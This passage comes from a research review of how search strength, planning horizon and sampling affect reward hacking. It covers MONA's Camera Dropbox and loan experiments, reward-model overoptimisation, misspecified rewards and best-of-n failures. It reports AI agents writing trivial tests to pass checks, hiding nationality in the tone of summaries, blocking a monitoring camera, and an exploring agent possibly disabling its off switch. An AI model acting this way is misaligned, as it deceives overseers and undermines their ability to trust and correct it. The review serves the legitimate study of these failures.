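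Agents that use probabilities have a similar difficulty. The expected reward for an action is conditional on taking it, and if the agent is certain that it won't, the calculation divides zero by zero. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes the same failure in logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements through a simulated betting market. A trader in this market can bet that an action would turn out badly. If the agent avoids the action because of the bet, the bet is never settled, so the trader loses nothing and can repeat it.

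Forced exploration blocks these failures. If the agent takes each bill at least one percent of the time, it cannot prove that it won't take the ten, and the statement about getting 0 is no longer true by default. The conditional probability is well defined, and about once in 100 tries the agent receives ten dollars and can correct any false belief. Engineers usually add exploration to help an agent learn, so this protection would be accidental. It would disappear if they reduced exploration to zero once the agent performed well.

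Critics object that exploration shows what happens when the agent acts at random, whereas the agent needs to know what would happen if it chose the action deliberately. Demski and Garrabrant raise the case of two robots that run the same program and can each cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 units if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both normally defect and each independently cooperates at random one percent of the time, a robot earns 0.03 units on average when it cooperates and 1.04 when it defects, so its experience favours defecting. But if the program deliberately chose to cooperate, both robots would do so and earn about 3 each. Random trials cannot reveal this, because one robot's random choice to cooperate does not affect whether the other cooperates.

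Exploration also poses a more direct risk, because an agent that sometimes acts at random may disable its off switch by chance, whatever it has learned about the switch.

### Imperfect optimisers that modify themselves

Weak search may be riskier in an agent that can rewrite its own program. Tom Everitt and co-workers proved in 2016 that a perfectly rational agent loses nothing by having this option, provided that it judges future versions of itself by its present goals. Tětek and colleagues asked what happens when the agent is only nearly rational. Their agent earns between 0 and 1 unit of utility per step, so with a discount factor of γ its future is worth at most 1/(1−γ). At the start, its choices may cost it up to ε units of discounted value compared with the best possible policy. They prove that by step *t* the expected loss of future value, measured from that step, can be as large as

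$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

A loss of δ units at step *t* counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ at step 1, so an agent that tolerates a loss of ε at the start may tolerate a later loss of ε/γᵗ⁻¹. With γ = 0.9, discounted future reward is at most 10 units. If ε is 0.1, or one percent of that, the tolerable loss reaches all 10 units by step 45. For example, the agent might replace itself with a series of versions that work well for about 44 steps and then never do anything useful again.

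Heavier discounting speeds up the decay. With γ = 0.99 and an initial error again at one percent of the maximum, the loss can become total by step 460. A low discount factor may make an agent less willing to make sacrifices for its own survival, but it also makes the agent give less weight to what its later versions will do.

By contrast, imperfect knowledge causes only a limited loss. An agent that optimises perfectly but has a utility function that is wrong by up to ε per step loses at most 2ε/(1−γ), however long it runs. It rejects any change that would make its future worse according to its slightly mistaken goals, so its successors keep those goals and the mistake does not grow. Tětek and colleagues prove similar fixed limits for agents with inaccurate beliefs about the world or too low a discount factor.

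The theorem describes the worst case and assumes that the agent can modify itself in any way at any time, that its utility function neither rewards nor punishes doing so, and that no human corrects it. An agent whose errors were random might drift much more slowly. Regular correction would also help, provided the agent allowed it. If humans restored the original program every 20 steps in the example with γ = 0.9, and the agent started each period with an error of at most 0.1, the bound at the end of each period would be about 0.74 units instead of 10.

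## Experiments that change how far ahead an agent optimises

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) reports the fullest set of experiments that change an agent's horizon and keep everything else fixed. The researchers shortened the horizon deliberately, but the results apply equally to a short horizon that protects by accident.

### MONA's objective

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training pushes the agent to choose, in each state $s_i$, the action $a$ with the highest immediate reward plus expected later rewards:

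$$\arg\max_a \left( r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\right] \right)$$

MONA drops the sum and replaces it with an overseer's judgement:

$$\arg\max_a \left( r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a) \right)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer when the agent takes it.

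MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high total reward through two or more steps, each necessary but not sufficient alone. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to control its present reward and approval, so it may gain by misleading the overseer.

### Two tasks for a language model

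In two of the three environments, the agent was the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, and each episode had two steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same rewards, but only ordinary reinforcement learning also credited the first step with the reward earned at the second.

In the programming task, the model first wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing one trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, then submitted code that returned its input unchanged. Its measured reward was higher than the MONA agent's, but it did worse on thorough tests that Farquhar and colleagues had kept back. (They had told the model to act as a bad programmer, since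 it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve, and they believe this affected what it tried during training.)

In the loan task, the model summarised an application and accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the applicant's finances predicted the rewarded decision 70 percent of the time and nationality predicted it every time. With a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

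The MONA agent scored about that much and the ordinary agent scored more, although the monitor rarely flagged either. The ordinary agent had learned to describe English applicants, whom it should reject according to the data, more negatively than Welsh applicants with the same finances. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary agent's performance dropped sharply, while the MONA agent's did not change.

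The monitor did not make the agent hide nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary agent still conveyed nationality through tone. They suspect that the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training began.

### The Camera Dropbox sweep

Those tasks have two steps per episode, so the only horizons to compare are one step and two. In the third environment, a gridworld called Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues could vary the horizon from 1 step to 50.

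The agent moves on a four-by-four board with two boxes and a hole in one corner. Its designers want it to push one box into the hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 for each box it puts in the hole and loses 0.01 per step. If it first blocks the camera's view with a box, the episode continues and it can put both boxes in the hole. A second reward function, which the agent never receives, represents what the designers want. It gives 1 for the first box and −1 for any other.

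The researchers computed the agent's behaviour by value iteration, which works backwards from the horizon to find the best action in every state. The agent therefore had an exact model of its environment and made no sampling errors. They based the approval on each state's value under a policy that pushes in just one box, and added random noise to imitate a less reliable overseer.

An invented case without any approval shows why the horizon matters. Suppose the agent needs 6 steps to push one box in. If it blocks the camera first, the first box goes in at step 9 and the second at step 15.

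| Steps counted | Reward counted for one box | Reward counted for blocking the camera | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.05 | −0.05 | Has no reason to push a box |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.90 | Pushes in one box |
| 15 | 0.94 | 1.85 | Blocks the camera |

The real sweep showed the same order. When the approval was noisy or absent, agents with very short horizons often failed the task, those with longer horizons did what the designers wanted, and those with still longer horizons blocked the camera. The change was gradual because the boxes started in different places, so the same horizon could be long enough for the hack from one starting position but not from another. With perfect approval, an agent that optimised a single step behaved as intended, so lengthening its horizon only added risk. Even with very noisy approval, at least one horizon gave good performance without any hacking.

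The short horizon helps only if it is long enough for the agent to do the task but too short for it to block the camera. In the invented case, that means a horizon of 6 to 14 steps. Farquhar and colleagues varied this range in another version of the environment by requiring one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes the agent needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. Larger boards increased the number of steps needed for both the task and the hack, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

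At the upper end of the range of horizons, the measured reward doesn't reveal the problem. In the invented case, when the agent starts to block the camera, the measured reward rises from 0.94 to 1.85 while the reward the designers care about falls from 0.94 to −0.15. An engineer who had chosen a ten-step horizon to save computation, and later lengthened it for as long as the score improved, would remove the protection the short horizon gave, with no sign of this in the score.

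Farquhar and colleagues tested whether a short horizon works only by keeping the agent from trying the hack. They used MONA to train a neural network that already blocked the camera every time. MONA replaced this behaviour with the intended one in about as many training steps as it needed to teach the task from scratch. The shorter horizon therefore changed what training rewarded, as well as what the agent explored.

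A gridworld suits this kind of test because the true reward is known and researchers can change the horizon while keeping everything else fixed, which leaves little doubt that the horizon caused any change in behaviour. But the width of the safe range depends on how many steps the designers happened to put between the task and the hack. We cannot infer from the experiment how wide the range is for an agent that writes software or runs a business, or whether there is one. If the shortest hack takes fewer steps than the task, there is no safe range, because any horizon long enough for the task is also long enough for the hack.

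### When approval depends on outcomes

A one-step horizon fails to prevent hacking if the reward for that step already contains information about later outcomes. In another version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model read each summary and make the decision, then used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary. The hacking returned, even though the agent being trained still optimised one step. The agent soon learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, because the frozen model responded to tone.

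The MONA paper describes a range of ways for an overseer to approve an agent's steps. In the safest, the overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves and approves only steps that would help. In less safe versions, the overseer delegates the prediction to a stronger forecaster or watches a simulation. If the overseer instead lets the agent finish the task and then rewards each step by the result, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

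In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) used simple classifiers, trained to predict intended and hacked behaviour, to provide approval. The best run showed no hacking, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time, against 99.9 percent with perfect approval. Heath used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most settings only once. An agent that rarely completes anything has little chance to hack, so these runs do not show whether learned approval is safe. Heath also reports hacking rates of 91.5 percent for ordinary training and zero for MONA, but these come from data released with the original code, so they are not an independent replication.

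Farquhar and colleagues state several other limits:

- MONA does nothing about hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, for example, the agent could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer.
- It gives up good strategies that the overseer cannot understand. They doubt that it would have found the famous 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which baffled expert players until its value became clear. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, whose reward hacking they thought developers could still detect and correct.
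- It removes an incentive without guaranteeing safe behaviour. A short-sighted agent may take the first step of a long hack because that step pays off by itself, and then be close enough to see the rest.

The researchers also tried an auction task, where they expected ordinary training to teach two bidders to collude. The bidders experimented with collusion but never settled on it, so there was no failure for a shorter horizon to prevent.

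### An outer loop that restored the longer horizon

An agent can also become far-sighted while its own objective stays short-sighted. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that can improve their future results by changing the conditions they will face. A news recommender, for instance, can predict clicks better by learning its users' tastes or by driving away users who are hard to predict. A recommender trained only on the present click should have no incentive to drive users away.

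One experiment tested this with a simple game. At each step the agent either cooperates or defects, and its reward also depends on what it did at the previous step.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent that defects always gains 0.5 now and loses 1 at the next step, so an agent that plans ahead cooperates if its discount factor γ is above 0.5. Krueger and colleagues set γ to zero, so the agent should always defect. Cooperation counts as a failure because it means giving up present reward to improve future conditions. Agents trained by a standard method almost never cooperated.

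The researchers then added population-based training, a method engineers use to tune settings such as the learning rate. It trains many copies of an agent side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. Each agent still learned only from its present reward. But at each comparison, an agent that has been cooperating for a while scores 0 and one that has been defecting scores −0.5, so the method tends to copy cooperators. With large populations and frequent comparisons, agents often cooperated.

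Part of the explanation is that the outer loop's evaluation covers a longer period than the agent's. When Krueger and colleagues replaced the outer loop with one that maximised total reward over a set number of steps, cooperation appeared again only if that number was greater than one. Population-based training produced cooperation even when it compared agents after every step. The researchers attribute this to a correlation between an agent's current and earlier actions. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago, so it is receiving the benefit of that earlier cooperation.

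That correlation can mislead a learner without any outer loop. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the rewards that followed it, mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs with γ at zero. Because the agent acted at random only a tenth of the time, most of its experience of cooperating came after cooperating, when it earned 0, and most of its experience of defecting came after defecting, when it earned −0.5. If each action had followed cooperation and defection equally often, cooperating would have averaged −0.5 and defecting 0, and the agent would have defected. These failures occurred only from a particular starting point, which included one invented memory of a bad result from defecting. Without it, the agent always learned to defect.

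To remedy this, Krueger and colleagues moved the agents between copies of the environment at every step, so that the benefit of cooperating went to whichever agent came next. In the game, cooperation fell close to its level without an outer loop, although it still reached 20 percent with ten agents and a comparison after every step. Moving the agents also prevented all the Q-learning failures.

The remedy did not work in a simulated news recommender, where showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic and users became more or less loyal depending on what they saw. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but also made users' interests change faster and further. Moving recommenders between groups of users barely affected these changes, probably because the groups had diverged and needed different recommendations.

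The game was deliberately simple so that any agent with an incentive to cooperate could act on it. Failing the test is therefore informative, and the methods that failed it also caused more drift in the recommender. Passing it is weaker evidence, as the remedy's results in the two environments show.

These agents' longer horizon came from the tuning procedure, so someone who inspected only the agents would have found a discount factor of zero and might have concluded that they could not act for the sake of later reward. A company could create a similar outer loop by hand if it regularly retrained a short-sighted recommender and kept whichever version had the best monthly figures. Developers could do the same with MONA if they trained many agents and kept those with the highest total measured reward, since they would be selecting for hacks that the training did not reward.

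### Short horizons when data is scarce

A short horizon can improve an agent's performance even when its reward is exactly right. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied planners that learn a model of their environment from limited data. The planners chose a policy using a discount factor γ, but the researchers evaluated that policy in the true environment using a larger one, γ_eval.

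A planner that looks far ahead can overfit to errors in its model, for example by choosing a route that looks good only because a few observations happened to turn out well. Jiang and colleagues show that a lower discount factor (γ) limits this overfitting by reducing the number of policies the planner might choose. When γ = 0 and there are no ties, the only policy that can be optimal is to take the highest immediate reward in every state. As γ rises, more policies become optimal for some possible model. With ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 policies eventually do.

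With high probability, the loss compared with the best possible policy is at most

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}\,R_{\max} \;+\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $n$ the number of observations of each action in each state, $|S|$ and $|A|$ the numbers of states and actions, $|\Pi_\gamma|$ the number of policies that could be optimal, and $\delta$ the probability that the bound fails. The left-hand term is the cost of ignoring distant rewards. With γ_eval = 0.99, it is 90 times the largest reward at γ = 0.9 and zero at γ = 0.99. The right-hand term is the cost of errors in the model, and the fraction in front of its square root grows a hundredfold between the same two values. More data shrinks the right-hand term, so the best γ rises.

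The bound is too loose to predict actual losses. With ten states, two actions and 100 observations of each action in each state, it allows a loss of about 99 times the largest reward, and the greatest possible loss is only 100 times that reward. The experiments are more convincing. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of this size and gave the planner between 5 and 50 short sequences of experience. On average, the best discount factor was well below 0.99, and it rose with the amount of data in almost every environment.

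The same pattern appeared in a planner that had an accurate simulator but could run only a limited number of rollouts. Its best search depth increased as the number of rollouts rose from 5,000 to 100,000. A shallower search might therefore sometimes score better for planners like MC-AIXI, whose designers make them search as deeply as the available computing power allows.

Later work mostly agrees. *POMRL* (2022) also found that more data favours a longer horizon, and *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) found that shorter horizons may help especially when an agent sees only part of its situation. But a model that predicts the next step better is not always better for planning further ahead. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), the most accurate of three trained models at one-step prediction was the worst for long-range planning.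 The three also differed in how much past input they used, so the cause is unclear.

Shortening the horizon to prevent overfitting is different from shortening it to protect against a wrong reward. Jiang and colleagues evaluated their planners by the same kind of reward that the planners pursued, so a longer horizon improved results once there was enough data. In Camera Dropbox, the agent had a perfect model, so it had nothing to overfit. More data could not have made a long horizon safe, because the agent already predicted correctly that blocking the camera would increase its reward.

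The two kinds of protection can coincide for a while. Suppose a Camera Dropbox agent had to learn its model from a few trials, and no box blocked the camera in any of them. A short horizon might then give the best score simply because the model is poor. As the agent gathers more data, it learns what blocking the camera does, and the horizon that gives the best measured reward gets longer.

An agent's planning horizon could grow without anyone deciding to lengthen it. Jiang and colleagues recommend choosing the discount factor by cross-validation, which tests each candidate on data held back from training. This tends to pick larger values, and so longer horizons, as the data grows. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes an agent that adjusts its horizon in each state according to its estimate of its model's error. Both methods work as intended if the reward is right, but if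 it is wrong, they lengthen the horizon just as the model becomes good enough for the agent to exploit the mistake.

### Different ways of discounting

Discounting can also make an agent investigate less before it acts. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares an agent that values reducing its uncertainty with one that plans only for reward. At γ = 0.9, both made about six observations in a diagnosis task and then behaved identically, because the benefit of further observations lay too far ahead. At γ = 0.99, the agent that valued information succeeded more often than the reward-only agent, by 7 percentage points in that task and 22 in another. A designer who lowers γ to discourage a harmful plan may therefore also get an agent that decides on less evidence.

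Lamont and colleagues tried hyperbolic discounting as well as a constant discount factor in their test with a small immediate reward and a large one at the end of a six-step route. At most settings, the agent consistently took either the small reward or the large one. At one of the eleven settings, it planned at each of the 200 steps to take the small reward once more and then set out for the large one, but it never set out.

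If the large reward had come from something harmful, this agent would have had a perfect record while always planning to cause the harm one step later. A slightly different setting of the same parameter made the agent go for the large reward straight away.

Lamont and colleagues' third method, power discounting, weights a reward at step $t$ by $t^{-\beta}$, where $t$ counts from the start of the agent's life. With their setting of β = 1.01, a reward five steps away counts for about a sixth as much as an immediate one when the agent is at step 1, and about 95 percent as much when it is at step 100. The agent therefore becomes more far-sighted with age, as in Hutter's proposal for a growing horizon.

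For about 100 steps, the agent took only the small reward. It then began to alternate between the small and large rewards, chose the large one more and more often, and finally pursued only that one. Nobody had changed its discount function, its search depth of seven steps or its number of samples. A safety test that ended after 100 steps would have suggested that the agent ignored distant rewards.

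## Experiments that change how hard a system searches

Machine translation systems of the late 2010s worked well partly because they did a poor job of searching for the most probable translation. A neural translation model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the source sentence and the words already produced. The product of the chosen words' probabilities is the probability of the whole translation, and in principle the system should output the most probable one. But with a vocabulary of 32,000 words, there are more possible translations of up to 20 words than atoms in the observable universe, so the system needs a shortcut.

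### Beam search and the empty translation

The usual shortcut is beam search. With a beam width of 10, the system starts from the ten most probable first words, extends each with every word in its vocabulary, and keeps the ten most probable results. It repeats this until the most probable candidate is a finished sentence. With a width of 1, called greedy search, it takes the most probable word at every step.

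In the statistical systems that came before neural ones, a wider beam typically gave better translations. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, tested neural systems on eight language pairs and found that quality almost always fell once the beam passed a certain width. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian. Dividing each score by sentence length moved the best width to between 30 and 50 in most cases, but quality still fell beyond that, mainly because wider beams found shorter translations.

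In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) replaced approximate search with a search guaranteed to find the most probable translation. Adding a word can only lower a translation's probability, so their search could abandon any partial translation once it became less probable than the best complete one found so far. They translated 2,169 English sentences into German and measured quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100.

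| Search | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the most probable translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation contained no words. The probability of a translation is the product of many probabilities, one for each word, so a long translation can easily be less probable than a very short one. If each of 20 words has a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of about 0.0008. An empty translation is more probable than that if the model assigns a probability of 0.001 to ending the sentence immediately.

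A beam of width 10 drops the empty translation at the first step if at least ten words are more probable than ending there. A beam wide enough to keep it will eventually return it, because the other candidates become less probable with every word. The rows of the table differ only in the search, so the narrow beam had been preventing the system from wrongly returning empty translations.

When translations shorter than a quarter of the original sentence were also forbidden, many outputs were only slightly longer than the minimum. A larger, more accurate model only reduced the share of empty translations to 25.8 percent. Stahlberg and Byrne, who ran these tests, concluded that such systems need "just the right amount of beam search errors". A survey, *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), compares this remedy to "fighting fire with fire" and notes that engineers have to choose the beam width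 again for each new architecture or training technique.

### Replacing the narrow beam with an explicit objective

Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?*, worked out what beam search had been adding. They looked for an objective whose exact solution is the translation that a limited search finds. For greedy search, the objective is

$$\log p(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x}) \;-\; \lambda \sum_t \Big( u_t(y_t) - \min_{y'} u_t(y') \Big)^2$$

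Here **x** is the original sentence and **y** is the translation. The surprisal $u_t(y_t)$ is the negative log probability of the word at step $t$, so improbable words have high surprisal. The penalty is large if a translation includes a word much less probable than the best one available at that step. Meister and colleagues prove that as λ grows without limit, the translation with the highest score is the one greedy search returns. A similar penalty on sets of translations gives beam search.

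In the example above, ending immediately has a surprisal of 6.9 and the most probable first word has a surprisal of about 0.4, so the empty translation has a penalty of about 43λ. The full translation has no penalty if it uses the most probable word at every step, so even λ = 0.01 is enough for it to score higher than the empty one.

Meister and colleagues connect this to a hypothesis in cognitive science that speakers prefer to spread information evenly over a sentence. An empty translation puts all its surprisal into one step. Meister and colleagues tested several penalties for high or uneven surprisal on translation from English to French. Plain beam search scored 36.4 at a beam width of 5 and 14.7 at a width of 500. With the penalties, the score at a width of 500 was still about 36.

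The penalty deliberately imposed a limit that narrow search had imposed by accident, so engineers could widen the search without losing that protection. There is weaker evidence that evenness itself makes translations good. The penalties that measured evenness most directly did worst, and a much simpler correction, dividing by sentence length, also removed most of the problem. On about half of their test sentences, Stahlberg and Byrne used this correction to raise the score of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4, compared with 37.0 for a beam of width 10. A designer may thus find a replacement for a shortcut without knowing exactly why the shortcut worked.

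### Optimising a learned reward model

It is harder to notice a language model exploiting a learned reward model than to spot an empty translation, because the outputs may look fine and human judgments are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by using a large "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human judges. The gold model marked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimised a language model for the proxy's score and tracked the gold score.

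They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates *n* answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. To measure how far either method had moved from the original model, they used *d*, the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score, counted from zero for the original model, closely followed two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

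The constants α and β differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. Setting the derivatives to zero shows that the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The improvement falls to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times for reinforcement learning.

Best-of-*n* approaches its peak slowly because its KL divergence, log *n* − (*n*−1)/*n*, grows only logarithmically with the number of samples. With invented constants of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the improvement peaks at *d* = 2, or about 147 samples, and vanishes at *d* = 4, or about 24 million samples. Doubling the samples from 147 to 294 only moves *d* from 2 to about 2.2. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, *d* grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so doubling the steps roughly doubled *d*. (Distances are not directly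 comparable between the two methods, since reinforcement learning needed a larger one for the same improvement.) A limited budget therefore leaves much more room for error with best-of-*n* than with training.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 samples, then confirmed it on up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, which makes the gold score's peak higher and later. More training data also helped, and with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies were hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

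If the proxy's errors had been independent of quality and followed a bell curve, harder selection would have kept raising the gold score, as in the earlier example of choosing among a million actions with noisy estimates. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. They considered their models too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and warned that the curves may not hold for models that can.

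The curves are averages over many questions. On the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", and the best of 100 was about a tornado. The best of 30,000 described a pothole, and the gold model rated it slightly above the sponge, so the gold model is evidently an imperfect judge too.

Two later studies found similar curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) showed that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model, well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, extended the law to include the amount of preference data. With a gold model of 70 billion parameters, their formula accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation. All three studies used another model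 in place of human judgement, so none of them measures errors that that model shares with the proxy.

### More capable agents with the wrong reward

In those studies, true quality declined gradually. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that it can also drop suddenly. They trained agents in four simulated environments on nine proxy rewards, each slightly different from the true one, and increased the size of the agents' neural networks by factors of 100 to 10,000. For five of the nine proxies, larger agents earned less true reward, and in four of those cases the drop was abrupt.

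| Environment | Proxy reward compared with the true one | What larger agents did | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars merging onto a highway | Average speed instead of average travel time | Stopped the cars they controlled from merging | Fell suddenly |
| Epidemic policy | Left out political cost | Imposed restrictions before many people were visibly ill | Fell suddenly |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk instead of the patient's costs | Gave more insulin | Fell without a sudden change |
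| Riverraid, a video game | Surviving without shooting instead of the game score | Survived longer and passed more checkpoints | Rose |

The highway case shows why a small difference between rewards can matter. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it joins, everyone slows to 27 metres per second. If it stays put, the others drive at 30, and the average over all 21 cars is 28.6. The proxy reward, average speed, is therefore higher when the car stays on the ramp, even though its passengers never reach their destination. Smaller networks learned to merge with only a slight disturbance to the traffic. Larger ones learned to block the ramp, and the results for smaller networks gave no sign that this would happen.

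Relaxing other limits had similar effects. In the traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same. In Riverraid, longer training on a different proxy, which put too little weight on smooth flying, first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In the epidemic simulation, more testing gave the agent better information but slightly lowered the true reward.

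A larger network searches harder, but it can also represent strategies that a smaller one cannot, so the experiments show that a weaker system can be safer without isolating search as the cause. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Every detector they reported scored below 60 percent on at least one task, where guessing scores 50 percent.

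Evidence from language models is mixed on whether model size affects reward hacking. In a coding environment, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found reward hacking only above a certain model size. When researchers probed the models that hacked, those models could also reason about how the evaluator worked. In text versions of the safety gridworlds, *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that agents pursued the proxy at the expense of the real goal, and scaling them up to 14 billion parameters did not change this.

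### Sampling many answers

Best-of-n sampling lets researchers vary how hard a system searches by changing the number of samples, n. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, used it with a general-purpose reward model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. As n increased, accuracy rose and then fell. They also proved that best-of-n must eventually get worse in some cases where the reward model is accurate on average, because such a model can still make large errors on rare answers.

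The lower bound applies to every method that works by sampling answers and scoring them. Suppose the base model gives the right answer with probability 1/*C*, and the reward model has a typical (root-mean-square) error of ε. In the worst case, the reward model is unreliable about rare answers, and any such method loses at least ¼·ε·√*C* compared with always giving the right answer, however many samples it draws. With ε = 0.1, the minimum loss is 0.1 if the right answer appears once in 16 attempts and 1 if it appears once in 1,600.

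Huang and colleagues also designed a method that does not get worse with more samples. It penalises making any answer much more likely than it was under the base model, so beyond some point extra samples no longer raise the proxy score. As with a quantilizer, the protection comes from the rule for choosing an answer, so it remains when computing becomes cheaper.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four patterns that can occur as *n* grows in best-of-*n* sampling. True reward may keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper's theorem says that true reward changes direction at most once, whatever the true reward is, but this needs the further condition that true reward also changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases. Suppose, for example, that the top 10 percent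 of answers by proxy score are good, except that the top 0.01 percent are bad, and the top 0.0001 percent are good again. Best-of-*n* then returns a good answer 99 percent of the time with 100 samples, about 10 percent of the time with 100,000, and almost always with 10 million. A developer who has tested one range of *n* can't safely assume that the trend continues outside it.

Khalaf and colleagues trained small reward models on labels from a larger one and often saw true reward rise and then fall. They used a sample of true scores to find the best *n*, or to tune how random the final choice should be. When they built a proxy that was wrong only about the top 5 percent of answers, a well-tuned, partly random choice gave about 10 percent more true reward than always taking the highest score, with about 50 or more samples. The randomness is a deliberate limit on the search here, but tuning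 it requires at least some access to the true reward.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a simple reason why the result can reverse. Suppose a model is right half the time. Correct answers score 2 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers score 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Above a score of 3, correct answers outnumber wrong ones by more than two to one. Above 4, the two are equally common, and above 6, there are about 40 wrong answers for each correct one. The highest-scoring answer will therefore usually be correct among a few samples but almost always wrong among tens of thousands.

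*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) explains why even a verifier that only accepts or rejects answers becomes less trustworthy the longer a system has to search. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct answer and 1 percent of wrong ones. About 1 percent of accepted answers are wrong if the model is right half the time, but about 91 percent are wrong if it is right once in 1,000 attempts. The researchers had human experts check accepted answers, and the share of wrong ones was higher for problems that had needed more attempts.

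### Longer training and longer coding runs

Reinforcement learning can spread an exploit much faster than sampling. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), researchers trained a model for 20 rounds with a verifier that accepted some wrong answers. The share of test answers the verifier accepted rose from 69.5 to 99.4 percent, while the share that was correct fell from 30.5 to 2.2 percent. The same pattern appeared in all five runs. About 56 percent of the accepted answers were wrong before this training, so the experiment shows how an exploit takes over, not how a model discovers one. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that models stopped solving arithmetic puzzles honestly during training when an exploit took less effort, even though they were able to solve them.

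Evolutionary search, which repeatedly modifies the best programs found so far, can do the same without changing the model. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) found that three of five automatic scorers accepted programs that skipped most of the task. In the worst run on a scheduling problem, the 69 highest-ranked distinct programs all used the same exploit.

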